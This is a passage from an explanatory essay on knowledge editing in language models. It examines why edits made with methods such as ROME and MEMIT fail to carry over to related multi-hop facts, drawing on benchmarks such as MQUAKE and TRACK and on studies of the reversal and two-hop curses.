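"No answer" covers replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery". The old answer accounts for less than a third of the failures in every row, so an edit with ROME often changed what the model said about related facts without making it correct. In the artificial world of Hase and colleagues, by contrast, the edited model seems mostly to have kept its old answers.

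These percentages probably understate how often models repeat an old answer that a ripple effect should have changed. They are based on failures across the whole benchmark, including the preservation and relation specificity tests. Repeating the old answer passes those tests, so none of the failures on them could be old answers.

### Chains of facts in *MQUAKE*

For *MQUAKE*, Zhong and colleagues built chains of two, three or four linked Wikidata facts. One chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to the city of Pixar's headquarters, Emeryville. For each chain, they used ChatGPT to write three versions of a question that joins the facts, such as "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

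Zhong and colleagues next changed between one and four facts in each chain. In one chain, the first edit makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*. Watt's employer is the University of Glasgow, and a second edit moves the university's headquarters to Beijing. The correct answer, the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, changes from Emeryville to Beijing. To reach it, the model needs both edits and the unedited fact about Watt's employer. The full collection has 9,218 chains with false edits like these and 1,868 with changes that really happened. The experiments used 3,000 of the chains with false edits.

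They report three measures:

- Edit-wise success is the share of edits that the model recalls when asked directly.
- Instance-wise accuracy is the share of chains in which the model recalls every fact, edited or not, when asked about each one separately.
- Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chains for which the model answers at least one of the three versions of the joined question correctly.

The table below shows GPT-J's results when each chain's edits were applied separately from those of other chains. For the last column, the prompt included worked examples that state the intermediate facts before the answer, which encouraged the model to do the same.

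| GPT-J | Edit-wise | Instance-wise | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEMIT inserted nearly every edit, and the edited model could recall each fact in the new chain in 91.3 per cent of cases. But it answered only 7.0 per cent of the multi-hop questions, which joined those facts, even with three attempts at each. Vicuna, a chat model with seven billion parameters, recalled 99.7 per cent of the edits after editing with ROME but answered only 6.9 per cent of the multi-hop questions.

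### The unedited model as a control

Unedited GPT-J, shown in the first row of the table, recalled every fact in every chain, because Zhong and colleagues had discarded the chains for which it couldn't. It still answered only 40.5 per cent of the joined questions. Since GPT-J was already bad at combining facts before editing, MEMIT's 7.0 per cent should be compared with 40.5 per cent rather than 100. Editing still reduced the model's score by more than four-fifths.

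Even 40.5 per cent may overstate how well GPT-J combined facts. Articles about *WALL-E* may well mention Pixar and Emeryville together, so the model could answer the original question from memory without working through the chain. No article connects *WALL-E* with the University of Glasgow, so an edited model has to combine the facts. Some of the fall in its score may reflect the loss of this shortcut.

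The results by chain length hint at such shortcuts. When unedited GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, it answered 39.5 per cent of two-hop questions and 52.4 per cent of four-hop questions, although a model that worked through each step should find longer chains harder. This is probably because many long chains in the collection end in a country's capital, its official language or a continent, which are easy to guess. For example, because the collection is mostly American and British, "English" is a good guess for the official language of a person's country of citizenship.

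### Questions with conflicting answers

Zhong and colleagues also put the edits for many chains into the model at once, which is closer to how a developer would update a model. But the edits for one chain can then make the expected answer to another wrong. For example, one chain's edits might move the University of Glasgow to Beijing while another chain relies on the university still being in Glasgow. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked the 3,000 chains and found that edits from elsewhere in the set made the expected answers wrong for 998 of them.

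The conflicts arise only when testers pool edits, so they can't explain why GPT-J did badly when each chain was edited alone. They also seem to have had little effect on the scores of weight editors. Wang and colleagues removed the 998 chains and tested MEND on a seven-billion-weight chat version of LLaMA-2. With the edits for 100 chains made at once, MEND scored 7.2 per cent on the original set and 7.7 per cent on the cleaned one. With all the edits made at once, it scored 3.9 and 4.1 per cent.

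Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, and the figures here come from the revised version of their paper. Other researchers' scores on the older set with pooled edits are harder to interpret, especially for methods accurate enough to be limited by wrong answer keys.

### Keeping the edits in a separate memory

Zhong and colleagues proposed an alternative called MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in a searchable memory. The model breaks a multi-hop question into smaller ones and gives a tentative answer to the first. A search tool finds the stored sentence closest to that question, and the model checks whether the sentence contradicts its tentative answer. If it does, the model uses the stored fact instead. It repeats these steps until it reaches a final answer.

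With one chain's edits in memory, GPT-J answered 38.9 per cent of the questions using MeLLo, compared with 11.8 per cent when it was edited with MEMIT and wrote out its reasoning. The unedited model answered almost the same share of the original questions, 39.5 per cent. The comparison between MeLLo and MEMIT changes two things, since MeLLo keeps the fact in text and also takes the model through the question step by step. But the MeLLo result does show that GPT-J can answer some questions about the altered chains.

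MeLLo has a different weakness: its search misses relevant edits more often as its memory grows. GPT-3.5 answered 52.1 per cent of the questions correctly when the memory held one chain's edits and 30.9 per cent when it held the edits for all 3,000 chains. Over the same range, the share of questions for which the search found every relevant edit fell from 88.1 to 59.7 per cent. When the search did find them all, GPT-3.5 answered 73.1 per cent correctly, so failed searches don't explain every error.

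### Real updates and newer models

More recent work tests whether newer models can reason with several new facts at once. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACK, a benchmark with 500 questions in each of three areas. The first area uses Wikidata facts as of September 2025. One example question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which a model will get wrong if it relies on outdated information that Rishi Sunak is in office instead of Keir Starmer. The second area is programming, where the facts describe how to use current software libraries. The third is mathematics, where the facts are intermediate steps, such as the length of one side of a triangle.

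Feng and colleagues first asked each model about every required fact ten times. If a model's most common answer was wrong, they treated the fact as unknown and supplied it, either in the prompt or through finetuning. Their strictest score counts a response only if the final answer is correct and the written reasoning contains every required fact. They used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the reasoning.

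| Model | How it received the new facts | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | Not at all | 12.5% | 18.7% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | In the prompt | 13.1% | 18.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | Not at all | 10.3% | 27.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | In the prompt | 77.7% | 27.8% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | Finetuning | 10.4% | 28.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not at all | 22.9% | 35.9% | 79.3% |
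| GPT-4.1-mini | In the prompt | 70.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | In the prompt | 79.6% | 40.6% | 87.2% |

On the Wikidata questions, putting the facts in the prompt greatly improved the scores of Qwen-3 and the two OpenAI models but barely improved Llama-3.2's. Finetuning Qwen-3 on the same facts did not change its score, which could mean that the model learned the facts but could not use them, or that it never learned them.

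Feng and colleagues emphasize how little the new facts helped with programming and mathematics. The programming results, however, are weak evidence of a propagation failure, because the models already knew more of the required facts in that area and using the facts correctly doesn't guarantee a working program. The reasoning of o4-mini contained all the required facts in 77.0 per cent of programming questions, but the model passed the strict test in only 40.6 per cent, so many of the failures must come from difficulties with programming itself. Feng and colleagues also had two language models check the benchmark, which judged 12 per cent of the listed facts unnecessary for answering the question.

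New facts can also interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the prompt says that George Orwell died in Bucharest, that Bucharest is in North America and that Berlin is in Asia, along with an irrelevant claim about Harry Potter. Asked on which continent the author of *1984* died, the model brings Berlin into its reasoning and answers "Asia". Feng and colleagues measured this interference by adding facts that belonged to other questions. When the prompt held the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions, Qwen-3 8B's score fell from 77.7 to 51.5 per cent, or from 73.6 to 11.2 per cent when it reasoned at length first. GPT-4.1-mini's score stayed at 70.8 per cent, and o4-mini's fell only from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent.

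This sensitivity to clutter varies widely between models, and the stronger ones in the test were largely unaffected. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are small models from April 2025, so their results suggest that current frontier models would do at least as well when the facts are in the prompt. The results don't show what would happen if someone edited a frontier model's weights.

### Old facts that remain derivable

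Multi-hop questions test whether a model can work out what follows from the new fact. A benchmark can also test whether the old fact still follows from the facts the edit left in place. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school in Llama 3 8B from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, an American school of magic. The edit had a perfect efficacy score, but if the model still places Harry in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, the old answer can be deduced in two steps.

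Before the edit, researchers found 100 paths of up to five steps from Harry to Hogwarts in the model's answers. After the edit, they asked the question for each step separately, five times over, and found that 80 of the paths were still active. The model still answered even the direct question with "Hogwarts" at a fifth of the original rate.

To compare editors, Baser and colleagues calculate a score called indirect fact recovery (IFR). For each path *i*, they multiply together the probabilities of getting the original answer at every step, which gives R*ᵢ* before the edit and R′*ᵢ* after it. The score is a weighted average of the ratios between the two, in which a path with *nᵢ* steps has a weight of 1/√*nᵢ*:

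IFR = Σ (R′*ᵢ* / R*ᵢ*)(1/√*nᵢ*) / Σ (1/√*nᵢ*)

If the model originally gave "Gryffindor" and "Hogwarts" every time, and after the edit gives them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio for that path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An IFR of 0 means no path leads to the old fact any more, and an IFR of 1 means the old fact is as easy to reach as before. A second score, preservation, measures how well the model keeps facts about other subjects, such as which school Slytherin belongs to.

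They tested five weight editors, including RECT and PRUNE, on 1,406 paths, most of them from facts in *MQUAKE*. The results for Llama 3 8B are below.

| Editor | Efficacy | IFR (lower is better) | Preservation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| RECT | 0.708 | 0.487 | 0.823 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

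The editors that left the fewest paths back to the old fact also did the most damage to other facts. ROME therefore probably broke many of the paths by accident, and its low IFR is not evidence that it updated the facts that follow from the edit. An editor could do well on both IFR and preservation, because every path begins with a fact about the edited subject and preservation counts only facts about other subjects. For example, an editor that removed Harry from Gryffindor and left Gryffindor at Hogwarts would do well on both.

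If Harry transferred from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, he may well have been in Gryffindor first, and the model would be right to keep that fact. The IFR score, however, is calculated as if he never went to Hogwarts. Reporting the results to three decimal places also overstates their precision. Only 24 of the paths have a single step, so one more failure among the direct questions would lower efficacy by about four percentage points.

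### When the edit itself fails

Models recall edits almost perfectly partly because the targets are easy. In CounterFact, the dataset from the ROME paper, about 98 per cent of the new objects are a single token for the recent model LLaDA, though many names take several tokens. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested how much this matters for LLaDA and Dream. Both are masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right.

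Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to these models and compared each with an ordinary model of similar size on the same 200 facts for each answer length.

| Tokens in the new object | LLaMA 3 (ordinary) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

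The adapted editor calculated each edit only for a fully blank answer, so the edit did not account for the partly filled answer that existed once the model had produced one correct token. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the calculation, recall of four-token objects rose from 27 to 73 per cent in LLaDA and from 34 to 80 per cent in Dream. Samples of 200 are small, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

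These figures measure how well the model recalls an edit, not whether the edit propagates to related facts. A multi-hop test reveals little about propagation if the model doesn't reliably recall the edit. If the model produces only part of a new name, a wrong answer about that person's spouse is more simply explained by poor recall of the name than by a failure to connect two facts.

### Recall, silent composition and reasoning in text

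The same edited model can score very well or very badly depending on how the tester asks. The clearest example is the part of *MQUAKE* that uses real changes, mostly new officeholders, as in the Sunak edit. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

| GPT-J, real changes | Edits recalled | Multi-hop | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
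| ROME | 100.0% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The recall score requires only that the model produce "Rishi Sunak" after the right prompt. To answer the multi-hop question directly, the model has to link the prime minister to Sunak, and Sunak to his wife, Akshata Murty, without writing out the intermediate step. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT almost never did this.

Written reasoning changes the task by putting the new fact in the model's context, as an in-context edit would. Once the model has written that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak, it only needs to recall that Sunak married Murty. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that stating the facts explicitly helps edited models a great deal. A correct answer reached this way is evidence that the model can recall the edit and use it in text, but not that the edit changed how the model connects the prime minister with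 Murty when it writes nothing down.

How much written reasoning helps depends on the question. On the false edits in *MQUAKE*, GPT-J edited with ROME answered 37.3 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, nearly matching the unedited model's 39.5. On three-hop questions it scored only 10.0, compared with the unedited model's 31.1. Its average of 19.9 per cent therefore understates how well it did on two-hop questions. ROME did much worse on the real changes, even though three-quarters of those questions also have two hops. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is particularly good at certain relations, such as heads of state, so ROME may be particularly bad at them.

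Feng and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer from an outdated fact, for instance if a former president's spouse was born in the same place as the current one's. This is a good reason to score the reasoning as well as the answer, but doing so can also fail models that answer correctly. When Qwen-3 1.7B reasoned at length about the mathematics questions with the new facts in its prompt, its share of correct answers rose from 57.6 to 75.6 per cent, but its strict score fell from 49.2 to 7.1 per cent because the judge found all the required facts in far fewer of its explanations. On the Wikidata questions, by contrast, longer reasoning lowered the same model's share of correct answers from 90.9 to 51.2 per cent.

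Which score matters depends on how people use the model. A model working as an office assistant might have to address an envelope to the prime minister's wife. If it first writes down who the prime minister is and then looks up or recalls his wife's name, it needs recall and reasoning in text. If it addresses the envelope without writing out that step, it relies on silent composition, and a perfect recall score doesn't guarantee that it will write the right name.

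## Do the failures show that facts are stored one by one?

One natural conclusion from failed propagation is that language models hold their facts as a list of unconnected entries. Step by step, the argument is:

1. When someone edits a fact in a language model, the model's answers about dependent facts mostly stay wrong.
2. If the model stored its facts in a connected way, those answers would change too.
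3. Therefore, the model stores its facts separately.

The benchmark results broadly support the first premise for methods that edit weights, although scores vary a lot with the kind of question. The second premise is more doubtful. Suppose a company's database keeps each customer's address in one record, which is used for both invoices and parcel labels. If a clerk corrects the address by hand on a printed invoice, the next parcel label will still carry the old one. That happens because the clerk changed the invoice instead of the record, not because the database holds a separate address for labels. Judging the second premise therefore requires knowing what an editing method changes inside the model.

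### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward component multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the output to the hidden state.

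Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that a feed-forward layer works like a lookup table. In their view, each neuron between the layer's two matrices has its own key, the input pattern that activates it, and its own value, which it contributes to the output. Meng and colleagues instead treat the activations of all the neurons together as a single key, k, and the second matrix, W, as the memory. Multiplying them gives the value, v = Wk. The key represents a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and the value encodes what the model recalls about it.

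Viewing feed-forward layers as key-value memories doesn't imply that the model stores facts one by one. W is a single matrix that holds many key-value pairs. Every pair depends on the same weights, so changing W to alter the output for one key generally changes the output for others.

### What ROME changes

ROME picks one layer and replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

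The symbols have the following meanings:

- W is the layer's second matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix after it.
- k∗ is the key for the edited subject. ROME gets it by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
- v∗ is the new value. An optimizer searches for a value that makes the model continue the edit prompt with the new object, while keeping its continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original.
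- C = KKᵀ describes which directions keys usually take. The columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the gap between the new value and the layer's current output, v∗ − Wk∗, scaled so that W′k∗ is exactly v∗.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that Λ times the row is a matrix of the same shape as W.

Many matrices would return v∗ for the key k∗. ROME's formula gives the one that best preserves the layer's outputs for the other keys in the sample.

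The effect is easiest to see in the simplified case where C is the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. For any key k, the layer's output then changes by

W′k − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀk) / (k∗ᵀk∗)

The last fraction is the overlap between k and k∗. It is 1 if the keys are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A paraphrase of the edit prompt whose key has an overlap of 0.9 would get 90 per cent of the change, while a related entity whose key has an overlap of 0.05 would get 5 per cent. In practice C is not the identity, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change along directions common among keys from ordinary text, which tends to reduce the edit's effect on other subjects further.

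In the Sunak edit, k∗ is the key for "United Kingdom". A rephrased question about who leads the United Kingdom would get most of the change. But the edit should also change the model's answer to "What office does Rishi Sunak hold?", which uses the key for "Rishi Sunak". If that key's overlap with k∗ is 0.05, the answer will probably stay the same, however well training had connected the two facts. The failure follows from the formula, so it gives very little evidence of how the model stores facts.

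Locality is therefore partly built into the editor, including in later methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the shared objective of these methods as the sum of two errors, one for missing the new facts and one for changing the layer's outputs for existing facts. The objective makes no exception for existing facts that should change.

In real models, the overlap between keys also depends on the layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared GPT-J's keys for 500 edit prompts with its keys for rephrased versions. Average similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and recall of the edits from rephrased prompts fell with it.

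The overlap calculation doesn't explain the wrong answer about the prime minister's wife. Sunak's marriage hasn't changed, so nothing under his key needs editing. If the question mentions the United Kingdom, the edited layer should return something close to the new value. The model then has to use that value to look up Sunak's wife, and it has a limited number of layers left to do so.

### Intermediate entities that arrive too late

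A transformer runs through its layers once, in order, for each token. To answer a two-hop question without writing out intermediate steps, it has to identify the intermediate entity early enough for a later layer to supply the second fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found, as He and colleagues summarize it, that models identify the intermediate entity in early layers and complete the reasoning in later ones.

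Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, show that an edit can fail when a question refers to its subject only indirectly. They change the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford and ask for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The edited model still answers "Madrid". Locate-and-edit methods store the new fact in fairly shallow layers, under the key that the word "Spain" produces there. The question about Picasso doesn't contain that word, and the model identifies the country as Spain only after the computation has passed the edited layers, so the edit doesn't affect the answer.

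To find out when GPT-J identifies the unnamed entity, they used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into word predictions as if it came from the last layer. Information about the entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the entity in layers 17 to 19 made the correct answer less probable, while suppressing an unrelated word had no such effect.

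An edit should then work much better when its subject appears in the question. They tested this with PMET, another locate-and-edit method. The edited model answered 64.3 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain, but 2.9 per cent when it came second, as in the Picasso question. The unedited model scored 50.6 and 41.7 per cent on the two sets, presumably measured against the original answers. The premise that edits don't propagate was therefore false for the half of this test in which the edited fact came first.

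He and colleagues instead varied the layer at which they used ROME to edit GPT-J. They tested the edits on 240 questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. "Recalled" in the table is the model's accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact alone.

| Layer edited | First fact edited: recalled | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: recalled | Second fact edited: two-hop |
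|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Editing an early layer works better for the first fact in a two-hop question, and editing a late layer works better for the second. The result for the second fact is more informative, because two-hop accuracy rose in later layers even though recall of the edited fact fell sharply. At layer 5, the model gave about one correct two-hop answer for every twenty edits it recalled, compared with about one for every three at layer 20.

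Writing the same edit into six layers raised two-hop accuracy for the second fact to 39.8 per cent, but it also seriously damaged the model. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3 per cent with layer 5 alone to 17.0 per cent, and the model's text became much more repetitive. Zhang and colleagues had more success with IFMET, which edits shallow layers with an ordinary prompt and deeper layers with a two-hop prompt. On *MQUAKE* chains where the edited fact comes late, it raised accuracy from 6.5 to 33.4 per cent. But they built the two-hop prompts from *MQUAKE*'s own facts, so the edits may have been fitted to questions close to those in the test.

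These results count against concluding from failed propagation that facts are stored separately, because the same model can use the same edit if the editor also puts it where later layers can access it. But they also suggest that the unedited GPT-J seems to retrieve Spain's capital from shallow layers when the question names Spain and from deeper layers when it doesn't. If so, the model holds at least two copies of the fact, and an editor can change one without changing the other.

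Some answers are wrong simply because the edit is too strong. After ROME edited the first fact at layer 5, GPT-J answered 85 of He and colleagues' two-hop questions correctly. The number rose to 121 when they removed the intermediate entity from the model's possible answers. The same change raised the unedited model's number only from 121 to 125. In many cases the edited model was therefore giving the intermediate entity as its answer and ranking the right answer second, like answering "Rishi Sunak" when asked for the prime minister's wife. The old fact often remained too, with the original answer still among the ten most probable next tokens in 46 per cent of cases after the edit.

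A successful edit is also weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact. According to He and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between where a fact appears to be located and where an edit to it succeeds. He and colleagues' own results on CounterFact are consistent with this. ROME's efficacy was 100 per cent at layer 5 and still 94 per cent at layer 20, although edits at the two layers had very different effects on two-hop questions. An editor can evidently make a model state a fact by changing a layer that the model doesn't normally rely on for it.

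### Predicting where an edit spreads

If a model kept each fact in its own weights, editing one would leave all the others alone. Edits do spread to other facts, and researchers can partly predict where. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose a measure called GradSim. The gradient of an answer's probability is the direction in which to move the model's weights to raise that probability fastest. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two facts:

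GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

A GradSim value near 1 means that a small change in the weights that makes one answer more probable would also make the other more probable, and a value near 0 means that it would barely affect the other. On RippleEdits, with ROME and MEMIT as editors, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well an edit propagated. The results form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the clusters rather than a steady relationship within them.

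The mistakes are more informative than the correlation because they show that an edit spreads to whatever uses similar weights, whether or not the change follows logically. After an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original sentence and its negation are very similar, so the edit raises the probability of "Syria" after both. An edited model may also answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, because that answer's gradient is closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" is. When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language and asked about the fact in the other, the gradients were almost entirely dissimilar and the edit mostly failed to carry over. Their abstract associates all three kinds of failure with low GradSim, but GradSim is high in the negation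 case.

CLaRE, the measure from Baser and colleagues, compares two facts without computing gradients. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each fact's subject, at a single middle layer, and calculates how similar the two states are. They used it to predict how much editing one fact would disturb others, across three models and five editors. Its rank correlation with the size of the disturbance ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

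These correlations are less surprising than they look. ROME computes its key from the hidden state at the subject's last token, so subjects with similar states tend to have overlapping keys and receive more of the change. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation. And CLaRE predicts only how much an answer will shift, not whether the shift is a correct update or an error.

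Huang and colleagues found that both can happen because facts have similar keys. In GPT-J, edits reached the facts that should change more often when those facts had keys moderately similar to the edit's, but very similar keys could make propagation worse if the facts needed different new answers. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edit's. Like the other two studies, this one is correlational.

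"Facts are stored separately" could mean that each fact has its own weights, which is very unlikely given the evidence on how edits spread. It could also mean that a model learns each fact on its own, with nothing to carry a change in one fact over to the facts it implies. Overlapping weights don't rule this out, because editing one fact can disturb another that shares its weights even if the model hasn't connected the two. Looking at unedited facts helps show whether models make these connections.

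### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer when asked which A is B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats a well-known example, in which models can learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the terms in "A is B" doesn't always give a sentence that follows from the original. For example, "Sunak is a politician" doesn't imply that any given politician is Sunak. A fair test needs inverse relations, such as "mother of" and "son of".

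Models may fail to reverse facts because they learn to predict each word from the words before it. When a model learns to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", her name isn't yet in the text it has processed. The update therefore changes what the model predicts after his name, but may not change what it predicts after hers. ROME's edits work in only one direction for a similar reason, because ROME writes the new fact under the subject's key and not the object's.

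Controlled training experiments support this account. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the effect of word order from the model's grasp of inverse relations and attributed the failures to word order. When the training text contained facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether fixing the failure produces one fact that works in both directions or two separate ones. They trained models on some facts in only one direction, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", and on many others in both directions, then tested the one-direction facts in reverse. Models trained by ordinary next-word prediction scored close to zero. Models scored much better with masked training, in which they fill in words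 hidden anywhere in the sentence.

| Reverse accuracy | Masked model | Ordinary model with masked examples | Either, if training never hides the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that masked training worked only because it gave the models practice at predicting the first name from the rest of the sentence. Without that practice, learning the forward fact did not help.

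Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states. The states from which a model produced the forward and reverse answers were far apart. In the ordinary model with masked examples, a simple classifier given the difference between two states couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

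This is the best evidence that models store some related facts separately, and it doesn't come from knowledge editing. Coda-Forno and colleagues partly acknowledge its limits. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so it could have missed a more complicated link. The researchers also recorded the two states when the model was about to give different names, and the states would have to differ there even if the model stored a single connected fact.

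Ordinary text usually states important facts in both orders. A model from 2021 would have been trained on both "the prime minister, Boris Johnson" and "Boris Johnson, the prime minister", and could have learned each direction separately. It would then answer questions in both directions correctly and appear to hold a single connected fact until someone edited one direction and the other didn't change. In the same way, Abe's two beliefs in the steel subsidy example agree but don't depend on each other.

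### Joining facts silently

Unedited models do worse on two-hop questions than their knowledge of the individual facts would suggest. *MQUAKE*'s unedited control showed this for GPT-J, and the same is true of newer models. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on chains from *MQUAKE*. The models knew the second fact in 86 to 91 per cent of the chains, but correctly answered only about half of the two-hop questions when they couldn't write out their reasoning. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights answered 61 per cent correctly.

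Performance is far worse when training supplies the facts in isolation. "The Two-Hop Curse" (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that models finetuned on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" fail to connect A with C. The effect is weaker if the model learned one of the facts in its original training. Shi reran a version of their test in which finetuning links fictional people to real things, such as Zara Hughes-Marsjanska to the bridge where she works. The question then asks which city that bridge is in, without naming the bridge. Llama-3 8B answered 17 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent when the question named the real thing.

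Lin, Chen and Xu offer an explanation in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025). A model has to output B to complete "A leads to B", and take B as input to complete "B leads to C". It can learn both facts perfectly while using unrelated internal features for B in these two roles. The facts are then stored separately in a precise sense, because the model can't use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second. In the paper's artificial tasks, adding training examples that map each B to itself was enough to make the model join the facts.

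However, storage can't be the whole problem, because models also struggle when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that can only be found by following one of these links. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Even with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, only standard transformers reliably did better, reaching about 50 per cent. That advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, so the result doesn't conflict with the much better scores of models that can do so.

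A model can also lose the ability to combine facts it still remembers. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial facts and tested them on two-hop questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none correctly. They designed a model that goes through its layers twice and carries the intermediate entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word. Two of its three versions answered almost every question correctly when trained only on the answers. When the model was trained on every word of the text, as language models are, its accuracy rose and later declined because the second lookup got worse, even though the model could still recall both facts.

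### Telling the explanations apart

An edit may fail to propagate because the model stores facts separately, or because the editor is too crude to reach the model's existing connections. A third possibility is that the model has connected the facts in its weights but doesn't use the connection when it answers.

Inserting the right intermediate entity into an edited model partway through its processing of a question would help separate the three. If the model stores "the prime minister's wife" as a separate entry and never goes through the prime minister to find her, inserting Sunak at the intermediate step should make no difference. If the answer changes to Akshata Murty, the model can look up the prime minister's wife through the prime minister, and the problem is how the edit represented him.

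Shi did this experiment with finetuned models, which recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts but answered only about 30 per cent of 213 two-hop questions that depended on them. When the new fact was that a person is a Japanese citizen, for example, Shi ran the sentence "This is about Japan" through the unedited model and recorded the hidden state at the word "Japan". Shi then inserted that state into the edited model at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" and changed nothing else.

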